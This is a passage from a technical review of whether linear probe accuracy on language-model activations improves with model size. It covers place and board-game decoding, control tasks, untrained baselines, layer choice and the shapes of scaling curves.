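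Gurnee and Tegmark ran an easier version of the test, leaving out one type of entity at a time, such as natural landmarks. For US places, the proximity error fell from 0.262 with the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.203 with the largest. For world places, it barely changed, from 0.151 to 0.147.

### Longer activations and too few labels

Llama-2-70B's activations are twice as long as Llama-2-7B's, so a probe has twice as many weights to adjust. Width can also distort similarity scores, but its effect on a probe depends on the number of labelled items. Once the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are training items, the probe can usually fit any training labels perfectly, including random ones.

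Suppose there are $n$ training items and $d$ numbers per activation, all independent and equally variable, and the labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Without a ridge penalty, this noise increases the squared error on new items by an average of

$$\sigma^2 \frac{d}{n-d-1} \;\; (d < n-1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sigma^2 \frac{n}{d-n-1} \;\; (d > n+1)$$

The added error peaks when $d$ is close to $n$. With 1,000 labelled cities, it is about 43 times $\sigma^2$ for activations of width 1,024, but 0.14 times $\sigma^2$ for width 8,192. The wider model would look much better even if its activations contained no more geographic information. Karkada and colleagues observed this peak when they decoded years from word embeddings.

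The formula leaves out how much of the real signal the probe misses, and a well-chosen ridge penalty mostly flattens the peak. The world-places dataset, with about 32,000 training items, is also far from the peak. Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 there would raise the added error from 0.15 to 0.35 times $\sigma^2$, a slight disadvantage for the larger model. The effect of width is a bigger concern in studies with only 100 labelled cities, such as Decoupes and Guille's.

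Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how the number of labels interacts with model size. One of their tasks was to detect whether a short factual statement was true, and they fitted probes to seven Qwen2.5 models with anywhere from 32 to a million labelled examples. They describe each model's progress from random guessing towards its lowest achievable error with the formula

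$$\text{share of the distance covered} = \frac{D}{D + D_0}$$

where $D$ is the number of labels and $D_0$ is the number needed to get halfway. $D_0$ was 8,200 for the smallest model, with 500 million parameters, and only 240 for the largest, with 72 billion. With 1,000 labels, the smallest model would have covered 11% of the distance and the largest 81%.

Combined with the errors Wu and Wei measured at a million labels, this implies AUCs of about 0.54 and 0.86 with 1,000 labels, a gap of 0.32. With a million labels, the AUCs were 0.82 and 0.94, a gap of 0.12. Scarce labels can therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of model size, but they didn't cause it here. Overfitting doesn't seem to be the main problem either, since the widest models needed the fewest labels.

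One remedy is to give every model the same number of features. Barenholtz reduced the activations to 300 principal components, the directions in which they vary most, to match the length of the GloVe vectors. Llama-2-7B still scored 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, so width explains about 0.02 of its lead of 0.35 to 0.41 over GloVe. Within-country correlations fell more, from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.29 and 0.18. Matching dimensions can therefore penalise a model whose extra components hold real information.

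Probes seem able to decode coarse properties of a text even from very narrow models. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) compares a language model with smaller copies trained to imitate it. When the width shrank to 128, the accuracy of probes for six yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is in French or contains code, changed by an average of only 1.27 percentage points. Properties this easy to decode do little to distinguish large models from small ones.

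### Testing the probe with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their probes predicted the part of speech of words in sentences from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept it the same everywhere. "The" might always count as a plural noun, for example. Knowledge of grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*:

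$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real labels could easily come from being better at memorising. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points.

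Ranking ELMo's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reverses their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps the probe without requiring any grammar. Comparing models of different sizes by accuracy alone could be misleading for the same reason.

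Control tasks still reveal false positives in recent models. In one test in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the right colour of an object was among a decoder's top ten guesses 82% of the time for a Llama model, but the figure for random labels was 88%. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied control tasks to 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Probes for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. For a word's dictionary form, selectivity was near zero, although accuracy in the early layers was often above 0.8.

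Low selectivity is hard to interpret, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on random labels doesn't come from the probe alone, because the activations must also make each word recognisable. A larger model could score worse on selectivity just because its activations make words easier to identify. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. It takes fewer bits when a probe can learn the property quickly from the activations, and the method needs less probe tuning than control tasks do.

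Control tasks also can't be applied to maps unchanged. The words in Hewitt and Liang's test sentences had mostly appeared in training, but each place name appears only once, so memorising random coordinates for the training places wouldn't help with the test places. A more useful control would move whole countries to random positions and fit the probe to the scrambled map. If the probe scored nearly as well on that map as on the real one, it would mostly be identifying which country each place is in and learning the countries' positions from the labels.

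### Comparing with untrained networks

A probe can also succeed on an untrained network. Random weights transform the input without erasing it, so a property that is easy to read from the input may remain easy to read from the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating every analysis on a network with random weights.

The results vary widely between properties. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to design molecules. Probes did almost as well on an untrained copy for every chemical property, and for drug-likeness they scored 0.581 on the untrained copy and 0.586 on the trained network. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so it had clearly learned something, but the probes couldn't detect it. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes for true and false statements scored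 an AUC of 0.50 to 0.58 on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and 1.0 with its trained weights.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports that linear probes had a median accuracy of 0.653 on the activations of an untrained language model and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. That left almost no room for improvement, so the probes couldn't track later progress. To compare models of different sizes, researchers need an untrained copy of each model, because a wider random network may preserve more of the input than a narrower one.

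### Choosing layers and splitting names

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and Llama-2-70B has 80. If all the layers were equally good and their scores had independent random errors with standard deviation $s$, the best score would be too high by about $2.07s$ on average among 32 layers and $2.43s$ among 80. With 7,000 test places and an R² near 0.88, $s$ is roughly 0.003, so this would raise the larger model's best score by only about 0.001 more than the smaller model's. With 100 test places, the difference would be nearly 0.01. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect.

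The bias is easy to avoid. Barenholtz set aside a fifth of the training items, used them to choose the layer, then scored that layer once on the test items. For the tests that left out whole continents, he fixed the layer in advance so that the omitted continent couldn't influence the choice.

Tokenisation is a bigger concern in comparisons between model families. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names into several pieces, typically three, and the probe reads the activation at the last piece. A model whose tokenizer keeps more names whole has fewer pieces to combine by that point. Li and Subramani also used the last piece of each split word, and they caution that this may not suit every model.

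Barenholtz checked whether the language models' advantage came only from joining the pieces of a name. Averaging the input vectors of all the pieces, before any layer had processed them, gave an R² of 0.52 to 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, close to the scores for static embeddings. Most of the gain over static embeddings therefore arises in the layers. Tokenization also can't explain the differences within the Llama-2 family, because all three models use the same tokenizer.

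## Does decoding of board positions improve with model size?

A place's location can often be partly guessed from its name, so maps are an awkward test of what a model has learned. Board games avoid much of this problem. Researchers train a small model only on lists of moves, then fit probes to predict what is on each square. They can replay the games to get the exact position after every move, which gives them an almost unlimited supply of error-free labels.

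Probes tend to recover the board more accurately from larger models. But the models tested are very small by current standards, and probe accuracy in Othello and chess is so close to 100% that it barely distinguishes one model from another.

In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour. Garg predicted the board from who placed each disc, ignoring every flip, and still got 80% of squares right. A probe therefore has to exceed 80% accuracy to show that a model keeps track of flips.

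### Black and white, or mine and theirs

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, an eight-layer model that predicts the next legal move. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty did only slightly better on the trained model than on a copy with random weights. Small neural networks worked much better as probes, which suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

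A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes had performed poorly because of how the squares were labelled. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When the researchers relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" from that player's point of view, linear probes reached high accuracy by the fourth layer.

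The old labels fail for a simple reason. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them, while a nonlinear probe can do both. Because the turns alternate, $m$ equals the colour about half the time and its opposite the other half, so $m$ alone doesn't help predict colour.

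In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) tried both sets of labels on the same eight-layer model. With "black" and "white", accuracy was at most 75.8% in any layer. With "mine" and "yours", it rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the sixth. The 75.8% is below the accuracy of Garg's prediction without flips, so it is no evidence that the model tracks the board.

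Relabelling therefore added about 24 points without any change to the model, a larger gain than any increase in model size produced in the studies below. Someone who had tested increasingly large models with the original labels might have seen no improvement and concluded that size made no difference.

The choice of labels seems to matter less in chess, where pieces never change colour. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) labelled chess pieces as black or white, and their linear probes still reached 97% accuracy on one model.

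### From one layer to sixteen

The main studies of model size vary the number of layers and keep each activation at 512 numbers, so longer activations can't explain their results. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained four models on 22,607 human games of checkers. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models on 16 million human chess games. Both studies used "mine" and "yours" labels.

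| Game | Layers | Parameters | Best probe accuracy | With random weights | Legal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1 | 3.2 million | 72.6% | 76.1% | 0% of games |
| Checkers | 2 | 6.3 million | 79.2% | 76.4% | 93% of games |
| Checkers | 4 | 12.6 million | 80.0% | 76.1% | 100% of games |
| Checkers | 8 | 25 million | 86.6% | 75.7% | 100% of games |
| Chess | 8 | 25 million | 99.1% | 75.0% | 99.6% of moves |
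| Chess | 16 | 50 million | 99.6% | 74.7% | 99.8% of moves |

Checkers shows the clearest improvement. Probe accuracy was lower for the one-layer model than for its random copy, but 11 points higher for the eight-layer model than for its own. Going from two layers to four added less than a point, and going from four to eight added almost seven. The four- and eight-layer models were equally good at producing legal games, so the probe results showed a difference between them that legal play did not.

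The models may produce legal games partly from memory. Joshi and colleagues trained them for 600,000 steps, on 100 sequences per step. If each sequence was one game, training went through the whole collection about 2,700 times.

In chess, doubling the number of layers raised the accuracy of decoding board positions by only half a percentage point, but the win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish rose from 46% to 64%. Karvonen also used probes to distinguish games between weak players from games between strong ones, and the accuracy of these probes rose from 88.6% to 90.5%.

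In Othello models of different depths, probes at the same layer have almost the same accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues found that first-layer probes were about equally accurate whether the model had one, four or eight layers. The deeper models did better only because accuracy kept improving over their additional layers. In chess, however, the 8-layer model reached its best accuracy at layer 6, and the 16-layer model didn't match it until layer 12, so comparing them at layer 6 would have made the smaller model look better.

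*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers seven language models and reports accuracy of up to 99% on "unsupervised grounding", which matches representations without board labels, rather than on a board-state probe. The paper does compare small, medium and large versions of each model on move prediction. Larger versions made fewer errors, especially on synthetic games.

### Accuracy near the ceiling

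Scores of 99.1% and 99.6% look like a tie, but the error rates behind them are 0.9% and 0.4%. The larger chess model's probe makes 56% fewer mistakes. On a board of 64 squares, that is an average of 0.58 wrong squares per position for the smaller model and 0.26 for the larger. If mistakes on different squares were independent, the share of positions with every square right would be

$$0.991^{64} \approx 0.56 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.996^{64} \approx 0.77$$

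A gain of half a percentage point in accuracy per square thus corresponds to a gain of 21 points for whole boards. The rate of illegal moves also halves, from 0.4% to 0.2%.

Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true gap is probably smaller. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, measured both kinds of accuracy directly. They trained models to output the full state of a chess game, which consists of 75 labels: the 64 squares plus details such as castling rights and move counts. This is a different exercise from probing a frozen model, because the models learned from the correct boards, but the ceiling works in the same way. These are the results for their transformers:

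| Parameters (approximate) | Single labels right, human games | Whole state right, human games | Whole state right, random games cut to human length | Whole state right, full-length random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 95.83% | 26.69% | 12.38% | 2.63% |
| 8 million | 99.45% | 74.44% | 39.10% | 8.58% |
| 18 million | 100.00% | 99.86% | 92.51% | 59.45% |
| 40 million | 100.00% | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |

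The smallest model gets the whole state right 27% of the time, compared with the 4% expected if its mistakes were independent. The two largest models are indistinguishable on human games but differ by 13 points on full-length random games, which contain positions that people rarely reach.

A harder test can also change how models rank. At the largest size, the recurrent architecture Gated DeltaNet ranked second of four on the shortened random games but last on the full-length ones. Much of the drop came from its move counters, which were right only 66% of the time.

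Error rates, however, magnify trivial differences. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports probe accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% at three neighbouring layers of a 25-million-parameter Othello-GPT. The error rate is 13% lower at the second of these layers than at the first, though the model is the same. Karvonen's 56% reduction is much larger, but he trained only one model of each size, so some of it could be luck.

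Easy squares can inflate scores too. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tested this on a chess model by ignoring empty squares and pieces that hadn't left their starting squares. The linear probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed pieces and false detections, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. But the paper also used a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into many separate features) to reconstruct the board from the first layer, which holds very little board information. This reconstruction scored 0.01 without the unmoved pieces and 0.52 with them, because early in a game the move number alone is enough to guess most of the board.

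### More games or more parameters?

Balogh and Jelasity kept size fixed at 86 million parameters and changed the training games instead. These are their results for ordinary next-token prediction on randomly played chess:

| Training games | Probe accuracy, all squares | Probe accuracy, squares with pieces | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 84.2% | 60.1% | 96.3% |
| 2 million | 91.8% | 78.6% | 99.1% |
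| 10 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 99.9% |

The middle column of scores covers only squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts to hold one. The gain on these squares is 28 points, compared with 11 for all squares, because the many empty squares are easy to get right.

Over the whole range, each doubling of the number of games cut the error on all squares by about 25%. Each doubling of parameters cut it by about 21% in checkers and 56% in chess. These rates come from different games, layers and labels, so we can't use them to tell whether data or model size matters more. None of these probing studies varies both data and model size in the same game. More games also meant more training steps for Balogh and Jelasity's models, because each model went through its collection three times.

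Other comparisons give mixed evidence on whether training on more games improves decoding. Karvonen suspected that earlier researchers got poor results from an Othello model because its training set of 132,921 human games was too small. His chess models, trained on 120 times as many games, gave good results. In checkers, however, an eight-layer model trained on 16 million random games had almost the same probe accuracy as the one trained on 22,607 human games (87.2% against 86.6%). The model trained on random games also produced very few legal moves, so something else may have gone wrong in its training.

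Results also depend on the kind of game. Balogh and Jelasity built an adversary that always plays the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. It succeeds if the model replies with an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. Against their model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded 39% of the time from familiar openings and 86% of the time after 60 random moves. The same model made legal moves 99.85% of the time on ordinary test games and had a probe accuracy of 97%.

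### Changing the board inside a model

Karvonen tested whether his chess models used the decoded board by editing it in their activations. He subtracted the probe direction for a piece the model was about to move, leaving the list of moves unchanged, and checked whether the model's new moves were legal on a board without that piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from about 41% in both models to 90.4% in the smaller and 92.0% in the larger. He tuned the strength and location of the edit for each model, so the 1.6-point difference is weak evidence for an effect of size.

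Among the smallest Othello models, size affected whether a model used the board information that a probe could decode. Hazineh and colleagues changed activations to match a different board and checked whether the predicted moves changed accordingly. The intervention failed in one-layer models, even though probes could read the board from them with roughly 90% accuracy. It worked about as well in a four-layer model as in an eight-layer one.

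The location of an edit matters more than these differences in size. In the eight-layer Othello model, edits to the last two layers had no effect on the next move, though probe accuracy there was near its peak. When Karvonen edited a single layer of his smaller model, the edits succeeded 85.5% of the time at layer 5 but only 42.5% at layer 8, barely better than no edit.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their models. They trained some models to predict the board as well as the next token. For the model trained on 10 million random games, this raised probe accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100% but did not make the model follow the rules more reliably. An adversary trying to make the model err succeeded about 98% of the time, compared with 97% without the board training. It forced an illegal move in about 45% of games either way, and its other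 successes came from wrong predictions that the game was over. However, their probes read only the last layer, where Karvonen's edits also had little effect, so an earlier layer might hold a board that the model does use.

### Little evidence from larger models

The largest model in these board-probing studies has 86 million parameters, about 1/800 as many as the largest Llama-2 model. Learned simulators, which predict what happens next in a video game, could extend the test beyond boards. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two such simulators on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, R² was above 0.99 for the paddle's position in both simulators, but 0.81 to 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position and below 0.6 for its vertical position. The scores for the ball leave room for larger simulators to do better, but Zhang tested only one size of each simulator.

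## What shape does the curve of probe accuracy against model size take?

Most studies so far compare two to four sizes of a model, which is enough to show that probe accuracy rises but not the shape of the curve. Studies with a dozen or more models find that accuracy generally rises with the logarithm of parameter count. But accuracy can differ a lot between models of the same size, and the same probes can produce a straight, bent or flat curve depending on which score the researchers plot.

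### What counts as smooth

For forecasting, a curve is smooth if it meets three conditions. Accuracy rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, individual models lie close to the fitted line, and a line fitted to the smaller models predicts the score of a larger one left out of the fit. The line is

$$y_i = a + b \log_{10} N_i + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is the probe's score on model $i$, $N_i$ is the model's parameter count, $b$ is the gain per tenfold increase and $e_i$ is the model's distance from the line.

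Researchers usually report the correlation $R$ between the score and $\log_{10} N$. It's an awkward measure of scatter, because the same scatter gives a higher correlation when the models cover a wider range of sizes. Dividing the typical distance from the line, $s_e$, by the slope removes this problem:

$$\frac{s_e}{b} = s_x \frac{\sqrt{1-R^2}}{R}$$

Here $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the models' log sizes. A result of 0.6 means that a typical model is as far from the line as the line rises or falls over a fourfold change in size, since $10^{0.6} \approx 4$.

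### Grammar, deception and spelling

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tests the largest set of models, 25 from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Its simple probe subtracts the average activation for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, then classifies a new sentence by which way its activation points along the resulting direction.

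Li and Kim fitted this probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets of sentence pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They counted the probe as successful on a dataset if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels significantly and by at least 5 percentage points. It succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

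That is an average of 27 points per tenfold increase in size, but the rise is uneven. Every model except Pythia-14M, the smallest, succeeded on at least 27 datasets, or 40%, so the gap between Pythia-14M and the next-lowest score is a third of the full range. The standard for success is also lenient, since in five of the strongest models the successful probes classified an average of only 66.6% of English sentences correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

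In a second experiment, Li and Kim fitted a separate probe to each of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40. Model size accounted for 59.0% of the variation in success rates between models (a correlation of 0.77) when the probe read the punctuation mark at the end of the sentence, and 51.5% (a correlation of 0.72) when it read the word that made the sentence ungrammatical. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest success rate, 94.4%. The five models with the strongest results overall had 3 to 8 billion parameters, although the study included three models with 12 to 14 billion.

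For deception, the trend covers much larger models. In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) tested probes on 12 models with 500 million to 176 billion parameters. Probe AUROC rose by about 5% per tenfold increase in size, with a correlation of 0.81.

The choice of probe affected accuracy far more than model size did. The best layer varied between models and tasks, and single-layer probes failed entirely on some kinds of deception. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 78% on one test, to 0.91, so the single-layer score must have been about 0.51, close to guessing. A researcher who used only single-layer probes could have mistaken this failure for a limit of the models.

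In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) took more care than most to separate the effect of model size from other causes. They gave 16 models from seven families prompts such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is" and probed for the answer in the activation at the prompt's last token. For comparison, they probed the end of a neutral sentence containing the same word. They tested each probe on words it hadn't been fitted to, and subtracted the accuracy of a predictor given only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

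Asking the question made the answer easier to decode, especially in larger models. With each tenfold increase in parameters, the gain in accuracy grew by 0.126 for the last letter, 0.192 for the most frequent letter, 0.140 for the letter at a given position and 0.094 for the letter before a given one. The slope for the last letter was almost the same within model families (0.125), so differences between families don't explain that growth.

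Decoding improved with model size only in the later layers. The slope for the last letter was 0.162 in the second half of the network and −0.014, indistinguishable from zero, in the first quarter. Decoding also did not improve reliably with size when Acharya and colleagues probed the word's own tokens in the neutral sentence. The same property in the same models can therefore give a rising or a flat curve, depending on which layers and tokens are probed.

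The choice of layer doesn't explain the trend. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model and used separate sets of words to choose the layer and to score it. Reporting the highest-scoring layer instead would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, and by no more in deeper models. That bias is small compared with the slopes of 0.09 to 0.19.

Even when the layer is chosen fairly, plotting the best layer's accuracy at each model size can make it look as if a new ability has appeared. If an early layer scores the same at every size and a late layer starts lower but improves steadily, the curve will be flat until the late layer overtakes the early one and will rise after that, although neither layer's accuracy changes abruptly.

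The table puts the scatter in the three studies on the same footing.

| Property | Models | Parameters | Correlation with log size | Typical scatter, as a change in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 0.5 to 176 billion | 0.81 | 3.8-fold |
| Grammaticality, end of sentence | 25 | 14 million to 14 billion | 0.77 | 4.2-fold |
| Last letter, when asked | 16 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 0.73 | 2.4-fold |

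The last-letter probes have the lowest correlation despite having the least scatter, because their models cover a narrower range of sizes. The deception figure assumes that the 12 models are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the grammaticality figure assumes that the reported variance refers to log size.

Scatter of this size makes forecasts imprecise. The usual 95% range for a new model of log size $x_0$ is

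$$\hat y_0 \pm t\, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}}$$

where $\hat y_0$ is the line's prediction, $n$ is the number of models, $\bar x$ is their average log size, $s$ is the estimated scatter and $t$ is about 2.2 for 12 models. The last term under the root grows as the forecast moves away from the data. For a deception probe on a model ten times larger than the largest tested, the line predicts a gain of about 0.05, but the range is about ±0.09. Even this assumes that the trend stays straight, which it can't do for long as AUROC approaches 1.

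### The score can change the shape

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) show in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* how much the results depend on the choice of score. They gave Pythia models the start of a factual statement about a footballer, film, city or song, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They used a probe on the activation just before the answer to predict whether the model would recall the fact. They counted a fact as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true.

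| Pythia model | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing "forgotten" | Gain over guessing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 | 0.842 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 | 0.857 |
| 12 billion | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 | 0.846 |

As models get larger, probe accuracy stays nearly flat and then falls. The gain over guessing rises increasingly fast, from 0.02 per tenfold increase in size at first to 0.16 at the end. AUC jumps between the two smallest models and then levels off.

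The gain over guessing rises mainly because larger models recall more of the facts, so guessing "forgotten" is right less often. AUC is unaffected by this, so it's the better measure here, and it shows no sign of improving above 1.4 billion parameters. Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that a model needs some minimum size for this signal, but that the signal's strength doesn't grow in proportion to size. They also found that the signal appeared early in training and soon levelled off.

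These four models are too few for a reliable fit, but they illustrate the third condition for smoothness. A straight line through the first three models predicts a gain over guessing of 0.08 for the 12-billion-parameter model, well below the actual 0.12. A line fitted to the same three models' AUCs predicts 0.93, well above the actual 0.85. Extrapolation is also inaccurate for the place and date probes on Llama-2, where extending the line from the two smaller models to the largest gives an R² 0.07 too low for New York places and 0.12 too high for headlines.

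Ceilings bend curves too, as they did for chess boards. A common remedy is to plot the *logit* of accuracy $p$, which has no upper limit:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the logit rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in model size, starting from 50% accuracy. Accuracy then rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, even though the logit plotted against the logarithm of model size is a straight line.

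Acharya and colleagues found a trend created by a ceiling on probe accuracy. Their probes' lead over the models' own answers about the last letter shrank from 0.424 in the three smallest models to 0.013 in the three largest, with a correlation of −0.81. In the largest models, the probes were already 99% to 100% accurate, which left them almost no room to stay ahead as the models' answers improved. On the logit scale, the correlation was −0.31 and no longer statistically significant, so the researchers dropped the claim, as they had decided in advance to do in that case.

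Image models provide an older and tidier example. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) covers CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. The researchers trained linear probes to classify images and found that accuracy improved consistently with scale. Among models trained on the same kind of data, the results followed a straight line on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic. In terms of error, such a line means

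$$E = c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

so each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the error by the same factor. If that factor were 0.7 and accuracy started at 60%, it would rise to 72%, 80% and 86%. The gains in accuracy shrink here as well, so a curve can be smooth without being straight on the first plot a researcher tries. The restriction to similar data is important, since differences in training data are one likely cause of the scatter between language-model families.

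### Some facts become decodable at a threshold

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in individual facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked at 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they built a linear formula that turns the activation for the subject (France) into the activation from which the model predicts the object (Paris):

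$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

They calculated $W$ from how the model's output responds to small changes in $\mathbf{s}$, averaged over eight examples, rather than fitting it to labels as an ordinary probe would. To test it, they used the formula to edit the activation for one subject to try to make the model give another subject's answer. For example, an edit might aim to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The *causality* score is the share of edits that worked.

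They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average count for a relation passed about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter when in training a relation reached this threshold. Checkpoints that had seen 41 billion tokens followed the same pattern as those that had seen 2 trillion.

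These levels aren't strict cutoffs, since some relations scored well at lower counts. The counts are also averages over all the facts in a relation, so they don't show that any single fact becomes decodable at its thousandth mention. A model can answer correctly even when its causality score for a relation is low. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B's causality score for them was 44%, yet it named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples. The lower level for the larger models suggests that larger models need less exposure, though Merullo and colleagues caution that three models can't establish this.

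### How thresholds average into a smooth curve

Suppose every fact did become decodable at a sharp threshold of 1,000 mentions, and the facts in a test set have frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000,000 mentions. This range covers five tenfold steps, and the three from 1,000 to 1,000,000 are above the threshold, so a probe can decode 3/5 of the facts, or 60%.

With ten times as much training text of the same kind, each fact gets ten times as many mentions. The range now runs from 100 to 10,000,000, with four of its five steps above the threshold, and the decodable share is 80%. For $D$ times the original data, the share is

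$$\text{decodable share} = \frac{3 + \log_{10} D}{5}$$

until it reaches 100%. The average therefore rises in a perfectly straight line, by 20 points per tenfold increase, even though every fact goes from undecodable to decodable in a single step.

The straight line comes entirely from the even spread of frequencies. If most facts are rare, the same threshold gives a very different curve. The last column assumes that the share of facts with more than $f$ mentions is $10/f$, so only one in ten has more than 100 mentions.

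| Training data | Decodable share, frequencies evenly spread | Decodable share, mostly rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 40% | 0.1% |
| Original amount | 60% | 1% |
| 10 times | 80% | 10% |
| 100 times | 100% | 100% |

With mostly rare facts, accuracy would barely change over a wide range of model sizes and then jump suddenly. With the even spread, it would rise steadily until it stopped abruptly at the ceiling. Both curves come from the same rule for learning each fact. This could partly explain why gains shrank with size for well-known world places but grew for obscure New York addresses, though the researchers had page views only for the world places and didn't have counts of how often either group was mentioned.

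Model size can have a similar effect by lowering the threshold, which seemed to fall from 4,000 mentions to 1,000 between OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. A drop of that size would raise the decodable share of the evenly spread facts from 48% to 60% without any extra data, which works out to 14 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

Someone who knew how often each fact appears in the training text could therefore predict where the average curve will bend and roughly which facts will become decodable next, neither of which can be predicted from the average alone.

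### Do wide models organise their layers differently?

Another possible break involves a model's width. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) examines seven Pythia models and three from other families. It compares the distances between activations in each layer with the directions that matter for the *unembedding*, the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. At each model's best layer, the distances matched these directions 9 to 24 standard deviations better than they matched random directions.

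In the later layers, however, models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost the match during training, even as their predictions improved, while models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Xu attributed the difference to limited capacity. The narrow models still contained the predictive information, but stronger directions in the activations masked it. A measure based on distances could therefore change sharply between two model sizes while the loss (the error in predicting the next token) falls smoothly.

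The evidence for a sharp break is weak. In the Pythia family, the boundary falls between the 410-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models, and no model has a width in between, so a steep but gradual change would look the same. The larger model also has fewer layers (16 instead of 24), so width isn't the only difference. Xu rewrote the paper in November 2026 as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and its main text no longer includes the contrast between narrow and wide models. The new main result is that in all ten models tested, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, predictions change several times more when the last activation is moved in the directions that the unembedding amplifies least than when it is moved the same distance in a random direction.

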